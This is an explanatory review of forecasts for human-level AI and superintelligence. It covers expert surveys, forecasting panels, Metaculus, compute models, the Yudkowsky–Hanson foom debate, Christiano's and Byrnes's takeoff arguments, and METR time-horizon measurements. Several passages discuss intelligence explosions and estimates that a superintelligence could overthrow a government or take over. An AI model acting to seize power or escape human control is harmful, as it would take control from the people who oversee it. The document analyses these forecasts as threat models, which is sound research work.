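The 2023 survey's HLMI question was about every task, but a review by Sarma and colleagues, which language models drafted under human direction, describes it as being about matching a typical human in most professions. That wording comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. The mistake makes the gap look less strange than it is, because matching a typical worker in most professions would be far easier than automating all of them.

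Many respondents probably don't have a date in mind beforehand, and work one out from whatever the question makes them think of. If so, the dates are weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. Changes between survey rounds are better evidence, because the wording stayed the same. On both questions, the researchers moved towards earlier dates.

Adamczewski points out that people report the HLMI figure far more often than the labour figure, so most readers see only the earlier of the two. He would combine the answers to both questions and give a range, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. He is moderately confident that combining them is an improvement.

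Analysts must also choose whether to average the respondents' curves or take the middle one. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by some year at 95%, 20% and 20%. The average is 45% and the middle answer is 20%, so one confident respondent more than doubles the group's figure. Adamczewski found that switching from the average to the middle answer changes the survey's numbers a great deal, but he has very low confidence that it improves them. Neither method is clearly right, because a confident minority may know something the others don't or may be overconfident.

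Grace's team surveyed more than 1,000 researchers for the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results 21 months later, in September 2026. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in the month the survey was published.

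The 28-year error about mathematics shows that the median forecast of a large expert sample can be wrong by decades on an ability that matters for AI research. The same researchers may still be right about plumbing or management.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The panel also includes members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records of predicting events. Because the membership is fairly stable, a change in the results is more likely to come from panelists changing their minds than from a change in who was surveyed.

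Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included the AGI question behind the panel's 2050 median. The Forecasting Research Institute required a commercially available system that, within a cost cap, matches the top 10% of professionals in 2025 on 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A footnote to the institute's post describes the milestone as beating the top human performance, which is a higher bar, so the fuller definition is the better one to quote with the result.

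Panellists forecast whether and when the panel would agree that AGI exists, rather than when AGI would arrive. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The 2050 date therefore leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not reach agreement this century. Multiplying each figure by 80% gives overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the chance rises evenly between the last two dates, it passes 50% in about 2057. The calculation is rough because it multiplies medians that may come from different people, but the panel's date is later than the one usually quoted when it is put on the same terms as the AI Impacts surveys.

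Several parts of the definition also push the date well past when such a system first exists. A system that a laboratory built and kept for its own research would not count until customers could buy it. A system that beat professionals in every office job except one would not qualify. Half of the panel would still have to be convinced. Someone could accept LEAP's date of 2050 and also believe the early-system claim if they thought the leading laboratory would have a superhuman AI researcher long before AI covered every occupation.

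Forecasts of how a panel will vote are easy to misreport. In an earlier wave, the average expert thought that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had most closely followed a "rapid" scenario. The institute at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But if every panellist were certain that 23% would choose the rapid scenario and 77% a slower one, they would see almost no chance of a majority for "rapid", and the reported figure would still be 23%. A critic writing as titotal pointed out the error, and the institute corrected its report, according to an update under *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel.

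### Experts and superforecasters

The experts and superforecasters in wave 8 both gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, though the superforecasters' median date was slightly earlier, at 2047. The superforecasters gave a median of 2028 for when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The experts' median was 2030, and the public's was 2037.

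Superforecasters have looked much more sceptical elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study on whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave this a 20% chance and superforecasters 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long research projects, so much of their doubt seems to have been about whether AI would become that good at research.

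The superforecasters have also raised their expectations of AI's impact more than the experts have. In mid-2025 and again in wave 8, LEAP panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade (such as credit cards), level 8 one of the century (electricity) and level 9 one of the millennium (agriculture). Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

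In wave 8, the experts gave on average a 35% chance to level 8 and another 35% to levels 9 and 10 combined. The figure for levels 9 and 10 is higher than the roughly 20% chance of agreed AGI by 2039, though the two are not strictly comparable because the first is an average and the second comes from medians. Even so, some experts appear to think AI could matter as much as agriculture before it meets the panel's definition of AGI.

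Respondents also disagree widely, which the medians don't show. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the chance at around 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. Their estimates differed this much even though they had access to much the same evidence.

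### Metaculus

Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, give much earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues report that the site's median forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

Metaculus's AGI questions require one unified system to pass every listed test, so a collection of specialised products would not count. Of the forecasts here, these come closest to predicting when a single system will match human abilities. Users have moved their predicted dates sharply earlier, even for versions of the question that include robotics.

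A system could pass a fixed list of tests and still be unable to do most jobs. Metaculus has to choose tests whose results someone can check, and Sarma and colleagues think this makes its target easier to reach than many common definitions of AGI. A Metaculus user could, without contradiction, expect a unified system to pass the tests in 2033 and HLMI to arrive in 2050. Disagreement about the pace of progress therefore can't explain all of the 17 years between the Metaculus date and LEAP's.

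### Why the methods disagree

Some forecasters model computing power instead of asking people for a date. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to match the human brain and projected when developers could afford that much. Sarma and colleagues report that her median estimate was about 2050 and later analyses with updated trends give dates around 2030.

The date such a model gives depends directly on its inputs, so it moves earlier if developers spend more or better algorithms get more out of each chip, whether or not anyone finds the result believable. The model's weak point is its assumption that brain-like amounts of computation are enough to match human abilities. Someone who thinks AI lacks an essential ability, such as learning on the job, has no reason to accept a date of 2030, however accurate the spending figures are.

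A trader who is sure that a prediction market is wrong about 2045 has to leave money in it for almost twenty years to collect. Sarma and colleagues add that few people trade on such distant questions, which would make it easier for a wealthy investor in AI to move the price. Both prediction markets and websites like Metaculus respond to news much faster than a yearly survey, and their users have good records on short-term questions, but neither advantage guarantees accuracy about an unprecedented event.

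The review finds, from a small dataset of past predictions, that forecasters tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. The 2023 survey's forecast for HLMI and LEAP's 2026 forecast for AGI both fit this pattern, at 24 years away, but the 2022 survey's date was 38 years away and the Metaculus date about seven.

Surveys, markets and models have all moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues treat this as a stronger signal because they consider the methods independent, but the methods draw on some of the same information. Researchers and forecasters see the same AI model releases, and a Metaculus user can read both the surveys and the computing models before making a forecast.

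Forecasts also depend on who is asked. People who work on AI may have chosen the field because they were optimistic about it, and Metaculus may attract technology enthusiasts. Sacher and colleagues found that 91% of staff at Anthropic, the AI company that ran the survey, expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, more than twice the share among American adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

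Researchers are similarly divided. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies, though 25 interviews are too few to measure the size of the difference. It is also not obvious which group to believe. Researchers at the companies see unreleased models and internal research, but they also have money and reputation at stake, and people who expect AGI soon are more likely to take jobs at these companies.

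Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted 2025's developments about as well as people who expected it later, so past accuracy doesn't yet show which group is more likely to be right.

### How old the answers are

| Who answered | When | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference authors | 2022 | HLMI | 2060 |
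| Conference authors | 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| Conference authors | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Agreed, commercial AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Agreed, commercial AGI, if before 2100 | 2047 |
| Metaculus users | Early 2026 | One unified system passing set tests | About 2033 |

By December 2026 the 2023 survey was about three years old. Its respondents answered before AI agents began to take over whole programming projects in late 2025. The LEAP panellists had seen that happen, but they answered four months before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd writes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The Metaculus figure is older than LEAP's, though the site's users can change their forecasts at any time.

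Most of these people would probably give earlier dates today, because Todd found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. How much earlier depends on why they expected a long wait. The results in mathematics give a panellist who doubted that AI could have original ideas strong reason to reconsider. They give much less reason to someone who expected AI to be slow to master the last few office jobs, with their unwritten rules and slow feedback.

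## The argument that one system could pass humans early

The claim that one system could pass humans early rests on an argument much older than any of these surveys. The British mathematician I. J. Good published its core in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky turned it into a prediction about a single project. Robin Hanson, whose median estimate for human-level AI is around 2150, became its main critic.

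### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. People would then never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

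Good's definition implies that a first improved machine could be built, but an explosion requires the improvements to continue. Each improvement might be harder to find than the one before, and then the gains could shrink until they stopped. Whether that happens depends on how fast the difficulty rises and how much each improvement adds, neither of which follows from a definition.

The argument also starts with a machine that already surpasses everyone at everything, so the explosion begins only after a system has passed humans. Good's reasoning gives no grounds for expecting that to happen early. He treated building such a machine as an unsolved scientific problem. Designers would first have to understand more about the human brain or human thought, and Good proposed a theory of how groups of brain cells might represent meanings and memories.

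SuperintelligenceRecord's *I. J. Good*, an entry in a collection of past predictions, quotes Good's opinion that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. No machine matched general human intelligence by the end of that century. The failed prediction is only weak evidence against the feedback argument, because the date was a separate guess about how soon the first ultraintelligent machine would exist.

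The early-system claim requires the feedback to start sooner, in a machine that is good at designing AI but still behind people in other ways. Yudkowsky later wrote that a machine well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann would clearly be enough to start an explosion, and that he became less sure the further a machine fell below that. He could still imagine an explosion starting from something that was in some sense less intelligent than a human.

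### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden local rise

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated the question on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of the live debate. "Foom" means an AI's sudden rise from unimpressive to far beyond human ability, over days, weeks or perhaps months. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky described a small programming team that combines published research with some deep insights of its own and, working in its basement, creates an AI intelligent enough to reprogram itself. People still call this the "brain in a box in a basement" scenario.

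Reduced to its steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Intelligence rests on a few general methods more than on many separate skills.
2. The range of human ability is narrow on the scale of possible ability.
3. Improvement feeds back into the improver, so a better AI is also better at improving AI.
4. One project can therefore go from below human level to above it quickly.

Human evolution is the main evidence for general methods. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, and the two species' brains are built on much the same plan, yet only humans have built rockets. A separate faculty for rocketry had no time to evolve, so a modest change to a general-purpose brain must have had enormous effects.

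The claim that the human range is narrow comes from the same comparison. Yudkowsky argues that someone of very low intelligence and Einstein have almost identical brains, and would sit close together on a scale that also included mice and possible machines, even though the distance between them looks vast to people.

If the range of human ability is narrow, a system would cross it quickly even without any feedback. Suppose a system starts at 0 on some scale of ability and gains 2 points a year, while the least able adult scores 100 and the most able 104. The system would take 50 years to reach the bottom of the human range and only 2 more to reach the top. If the most able adult scored 140, the crossing would take 20 years. With the narrow range, people would have only two years' notice after 50 years in which machines were plainly worse than they were.

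Feedback would further shorten the time a system takes to pass humans. Natural selection improved brains without becoming more intelligent itself, and brains improved tools and knowledge but could not redesign themselves. An AI that rewrites its own design would be the first product of intelligence to make its maker more intelligent. This part of the argument has since become respectable. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports on a September 2026 paper in which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warn that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion.

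### Hanson's replies

Hanson thought ability lies mostly in accumulated content, the huge number of particular things a mind knows and can do. During the debate he praised Cyc, a long-running project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand. If he was right, no insight about general methods can take a small team very far, because the team still has to collect the content.

Deep learning supports Yudkowsky in that one training method now produces systems that translate, program and prove theorems, but it also supports Hanson, because the method works only after the model has absorbed a large part of what people have ever written. Yudkowsky later wrote that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than the view he had defended against Hanson suggested. But those gains came from large companies with a great deal of hardware, and mostly before AI did much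 to improve itself, so they are poor evidence that a small team in a basement could build a system that passes humans early.

Hanson also argues that the gap between humans and chimpanzees mostly reflects thousands of years of accumulated culture. People can copy one another, so they build on the discoveries of earlier generations, and a person who grew up alone would not build a rocket either. The gap is therefore no guide to what a slightly better brain could do by itself. This reply was stronger in 2008 than it is now, because a new language model starts with much of the written record and doesn't have to repeat those thousands of years.

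Hanson used an imaginary company called UberTool to argue against the idea that feedback is special. The company finds a set of tools that help improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. Tools have always helped to improve other tools, and bursts of such improvement usually run out quickly. Hanson counted at most three in history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy for a long time.

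The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and in 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart was right about what computers would become and had a head start of years. Yet the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

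Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He argued that the important factor was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, and he thought this explained why human brains, unlike Engelbart, had taken over the world. Hanson replied that he could not see why AIs would gain more from their earlier successes than a team of people with good tools.

Yudkowsky has the stronger argument here. Engelbart's tools made it easier to write and share ideas, but the same few people still had to have the ideas. An AI that does research supplies the thinking that was scarce. It can also supply much of the community a project needs. *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026) describes how OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a system of 10,000 AI agents that produced 130 billion tokens (fragments of words) in 88 hours. Patel estimated that this was equivalent to about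 4,000 years of full-time thinking by one person. Brown, who works on such systems at OpenAI, said that using many agents is less efficient than using one, because no single agent has all the context, but is very effective if done well. A project with 10,000 agents has its own community of builders, but this part of Hanson's objection still stands because it has no community of users, whose complaints reveal which changes are any good.

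Hanson's remaining reply, about the step to one project, listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor in a field gets ahead. The lead is larger when a few design choices are crucial and smaller when many small choices matter, or when shared standards and leaks of information let rivals copy what works. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other, but farming and industry spread across many peoples, which Hanson attributed mainly to leaks. Past accelerations therefore came from whole economies in which everyone's small innovations added up. Yudkowsky accepted every condition on the list and added several of his own, so they disagreed about which ones would hold for AI. The gaps between today's AI developers are more direct evidence on this question than the spread of farming.

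### Christiano's continuity argument

Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be emulations, which are computer copies of particular human brains. Machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano took over the gradualist side of the debate, with an argument that doesn't depend on emulations.

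*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the world, bringing growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. The incredibly intelligent AI would therefore arrive in a world that its predecessors had already changed, with rivals not far behind.

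"Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. If the economy grows by 15%, 20%, 30% and 50% in four successive years, and by 100% in the fifth, the takeoff is slow, because the economy grows 2.7-fold over the first four years. If it grows by 3% in each of the first four years and then by 100%, the takeoff is fast.

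"Slow" is a misleading word for this, since a doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the recent rate. In a 2021 running commentary on the essay, Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss a passage that Christiano had titled "Slower takeoff means faster progress". Progress is faster because a gradual takeoff has to begin sooner. If weaker systems transform the economy before a superhuman one exists, large changes come earlier than in a world that looks normal until just before the superhuman system arrives.

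Christiano can accept that AI systems will help improve AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a model in which early AIs, such as a coding assistant, speed up AI research a little, later ones speed it up more, and near-human ones do the vast majority of the work. Progress accelerates throughout without a leap at any single step, and the last stages take much less time than a forecaster would naively expect.

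The obvious objection to expecting gradual progress is the contrast between humans and chimpanzees, which looks like a leap in ability. Christiano answers that natural selection did not favor chimpanzees for their skill with technology, so their uselessness at it doesn't mean that a nearly human mind must be useless. AI developers try to make every version useful, and are less likely to leave a large, easy improvement for a rival to find. Ngo criticized this answer in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, but afterwards moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

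AI's abilities have developed much as Christiano's argument implies. Programs that completed a line of code came first, then agents that could handle a short task, then agents that could take on a whole project, and customers paid for each. But the economy has not come close to doubling in four years. If a superhuman AI researcher appeared next year, the takeoff could count as fast by Christiano's test even if AI's abilities had improved smoothly, because the weaker systems would not have had time to transform the economy. The test depends on people putting useful systems to work promptly, and Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on adoption is a good reason to doubt that they will.

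### Byrnes's case for an undiscovered method

Most researchers who now expect an intelligence explosion expect it to come from large language models, built by large companies in huge data centres and improving steadily. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, returns to something closer to the older scenario, in which a small group builds the system in a basement. He thinks that language models will never reach superintelligence and that a different, undiscovered method will get there suddenly.

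Byrnes's evidence that such a method exists is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units with a broadly similar layered structure, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out knowing nothing. He takes the small size of the genome, which Erdil used to explain Moravec's paradox, as a sign that one fairly simple design lets humans farm, do science and build computers, though none of these has any obvious connection to life on the African savannah.

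Byrnes takes the premise about general methods further than most people who accept it. On the normal-technology view, engineers must do a lot of work to fit AI to each new industry. Many who expect superintelligence from language models reply that AIs will eventually do that work, but Byrnes thinks it won't be needed at all. People get better at operating a new kind of remote-controlled robot with a few hours of practice, and he expects a copy of the future AI to do the same, without being redesigned.

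Byrnes's estimates are far from the usual ones. He guesses that training a human-level system from scratch will take about one consumer graphics card, and a thousand times less computation than companies used to train language models in 2022. Once the new method does anything impressive, he expects superintelligence to need perhaps 0–30 person-years of further research. He contrasts this with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which, on his reading, AIs do millions of person-years of research to cross the same gap. If so little research remained, the rise to superintelligence would be extremely sharp even if the AI never worked on its own design.

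Christiano's objection is that if a much more powerful method existed, someone would have found it, or at least a weaker form of it. Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have come years earlier, but he offers a few exceptions, including wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. He also points out that researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the cortex learns and have not succeeded, even though an answer certainly exists.

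This shows that a method can exist for a long time without anyone finding it, but not that the method takes little compute to run or is nearly finished once it starts to work. Most of the conclusion depends on those estimates, which rest on Byrnes's opinions about what the brain computes. The cortex is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because people had roughly modern brains for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed, and each person still needs about twenty years of upbringing. Hanson would attribute people's later abilities to the knowledge they acquired. Byrnes would have to reply that a machine can acquire that knowledge much faster, which is plausible for anything in a book and less so for tacit knowledge.

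Byrnes also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, then unsolved, as a problem that might have an elegant solution even though everyone had failed to find one. In November 2026 mathematicians had a proof, found with AI. Byrnes had expected language models to help find the new method only in the way that search engines and software libraries help. The results in mathematics make it easier to imagine AI finding the method itself. Byrnes was not sure this would matter, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards. But it matters a good deal for the date, because a sudden jump could then come at the end of the gradual process that Christiano describes.

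### Which premises the conclusion needs

In Byrnes's version, AI could pass through the human range quickly without feedback. If one method supplies every ability, and the whole human range is narrow on that method's scale, ordinary research could take a system from the bottom of the range to the top in a short time. Christiano's version includes feedback without necessarily producing a jump, because each system can improve on the last by a modest amount while the pace rises.

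The argument is harder to make without general methods. If abilities are separate, there is no common scale on which the human range could be narrow, and each ability crosses human level at its own time. The argument then works only if automated researchers master the other abilities one at a time. The conclusion can therefore rest either on general methods and a narrow human range, or on strong feedback and research being able to fix the remaining weaknesses. The AI Futures Project takes the second route.

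Neither route alone means that a single project would pass humans early. The leader's improvements must also stay private, or come so fast that copying them doesn't help rivals catch up. Yudkowsky's small team had secret insights. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to train a system once the method is known. He still expects one of them to get far ahead, because he thinks very little work separates a first success from superintelligence.

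The premises describe how fast a system would pass through human level, not when it would get there, so someone could accept all of them and still put the whole process in 2100. In mid-2025, Byrnes's estimate was "probably 5–25 years", or roughly 2030 to 2050. The later part of that range overlaps with what the LEAP experts expect, although few of them are likely to have been thinking of a system that could run on a graphics card.

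An early date doesn't require a sudden jump in progress. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, the leading gradualist, now gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year, if nobody slows down. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* treats an early date and gradual progress as a natural pair, and says OpenAI's strategy assumes this combination is the safest.

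The two claims are connected in one respect, because extrapolations like Hanson's assume a steady pace, which a sudden jump would break. In the example with the narrow human range, an observer in the 49th year would have seen only machines that were worse than every human. If jumps are possible, a forecaster should put more probability on early dates than the trend suggests. This is a reason for wider uncertainty, but not nearly enough reason to expect a date as early as 2027.

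### The return to Jane Street

Jane Street arranged a panel in San Francisco in October 2026 to discuss the question again. Patel's notice lists Daniel Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI as panellists, with Ron Minsky as host. Jane Street does not appear to have published a recording or transcript by early December.

Kokotajlo and Erdil's separate podcast discussion in late November gives some idea of how the dispute has changed. They disagreed about feedback, specifically the software-only singularity, and spent little of their opening exchange on whether intelligence is one thing or many, the question that had divided Yudkowsky and Hanson. Patel records that Erdil also named the software-only singularity as his main difference with Christiano. Christiano, who was the best-known opponent of a sudden takeoff in 2018, was by 2026 on the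 side arguing for earlier dates, though he had not needed to assume that a small project would suddenly overtake everyone else.

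## Forecasts of a superhuman system by 2030

In November 2026 several well-known forecasters said AI might surpass human researchers, or human experts in general, within one to four years. Most were reacting to a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was improving AI about twice as fast as the historical rate, largely because AI was helping.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
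| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Paul Christiano, interviewed by Patel | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | About one in three by November 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI equal to the best experts in every field | Expected by 2030 |

The first four forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

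A TED-AI could do AI research at least as well as the best people, so anyone who gives it a 65% chance of arriving before 2028 must give an SAR at least as high a chance. If they give the SAR an 80% chance, they imply that, if an SAR does arrive before 2028, a TED-AI has about a four in five chance of arriving by then too. The forecast therefore depends heavily on AI progressing quickly from research skill to skill at everything else.

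In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) doubts that METR's report is evidence about this step, because METR studied only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines usually expect the delay to come afterwards, when AI needs data from other fields, so the findings give them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli, who had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, finds the data obstacle plausible but isn't sure of it.

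Christiano disagrees. According to Patel, he thinks a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still have abilities that people would have very little chance of matching or controlling. He means systems "much better than humans at almost everything", a higher bar than TED-AI. He also put the risk of AI taking over within a year nearer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers go ahead at full speed. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

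Mowshowitz broadly agrees with the move towards earlier dates but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. If nobody slows down and nothing close to an SAR exists by the end of 2028, he will be surprised but not shocked. He also thinks many of the November revisions were overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how fast they were moving internally.

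Patel gives the latest date of the group. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, partly because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics. In the AI Futures Project's terms, that 2030 level of ability is closer to TED-AI than to superintelligence, because the AI only has to equal the best experts.

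The heads of the leading laboratories had given similar dates much earlier. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues noted in *AI 2027* (April 2025) that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, by about 2030. Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but finds the forecast imprecise and unlikely to come true.

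### METR's time horizons

Until 2026 the AI Futures Project based its forecast dates mainly on METR's time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent is predicted to complete with a stated reliability. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

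A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take human experts about two hours. Agents usually finish several times faster, and their chance of success varies among tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human testers started each task without background knowledge, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the project would often finish sooner.

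By early 2026 the tests were almost too easy to measure the best models' abilities. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the others. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on these tasks (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

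METR published results from a harder set of tasks on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months.

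The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for people who had failed the tasks, and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons are much less certain. If METR's testers were systematically slower or faster than typical professionals, by as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. That is about 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress at the current pace, which is a small error for a forecast that looks years ahead.

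In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found a different problem. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so models crossed that part of the scale easily. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is much harder than going from three minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed 30 minutes some time ago, so the easy stretch affects the older part of the trend more than the recent part.

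A bigger worry is that the tasks may not represent much of AI research, which requires judgement that no program can check. Designing AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments also require such judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for the November update, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

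Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the horizons inferred from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, were 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. If both kinds of horizon doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean that horizons on real work lag by about 18 months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply.

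Redwood Research had estimated a much smaller gap in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. It put horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies at a half to a third of those on METR's tests, with no sign of rapid divergence. On large software tasks that are easy to check, horizons were about 20 times longer than on METR's tests. The disagreement with Naam probably comes partly from comparing real work with extrapolated horizons instead of measured ones. A single horizon can't describe a system whose ability varies this much with how easy the work is to check.

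### From a time horizon to a date

The AI Futures Model starts from effective compute, which grows when a company trains with more chips or finds better algorithms. For each level of effective compute, the model estimates how much coding work AI agents and human programmers can do together. More coding speeds up the search for better algorithms, which makes effective compute grow faster. To predict when an automated coder (AC) will arrive, forecasters must specify how much effective compute it needs. Nobody can measure that, so they extend an observable trend, called an anchor, until it reaches a value that would plausibly mean an AC exists.

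The time-horizon anchor depends on a doubling time and a guess at the horizon an AC would have. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead adopted shorter doubling times, with medians of 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also reduced his estimate of the 80% horizon an AC would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The November measurements allow a rough version of the calculation. Going from a horizon of one working week (about 40 hours) to one working year (about 2,000 hours) is a 50-fold increase, or 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take 20 months, until mid-2028. Requiring a three-year horizon instead would add about six months. On these assumptions, the date would be later than this calculation gives, because the starting figure is for 50% reliability and Kokotajlo requires 80%.

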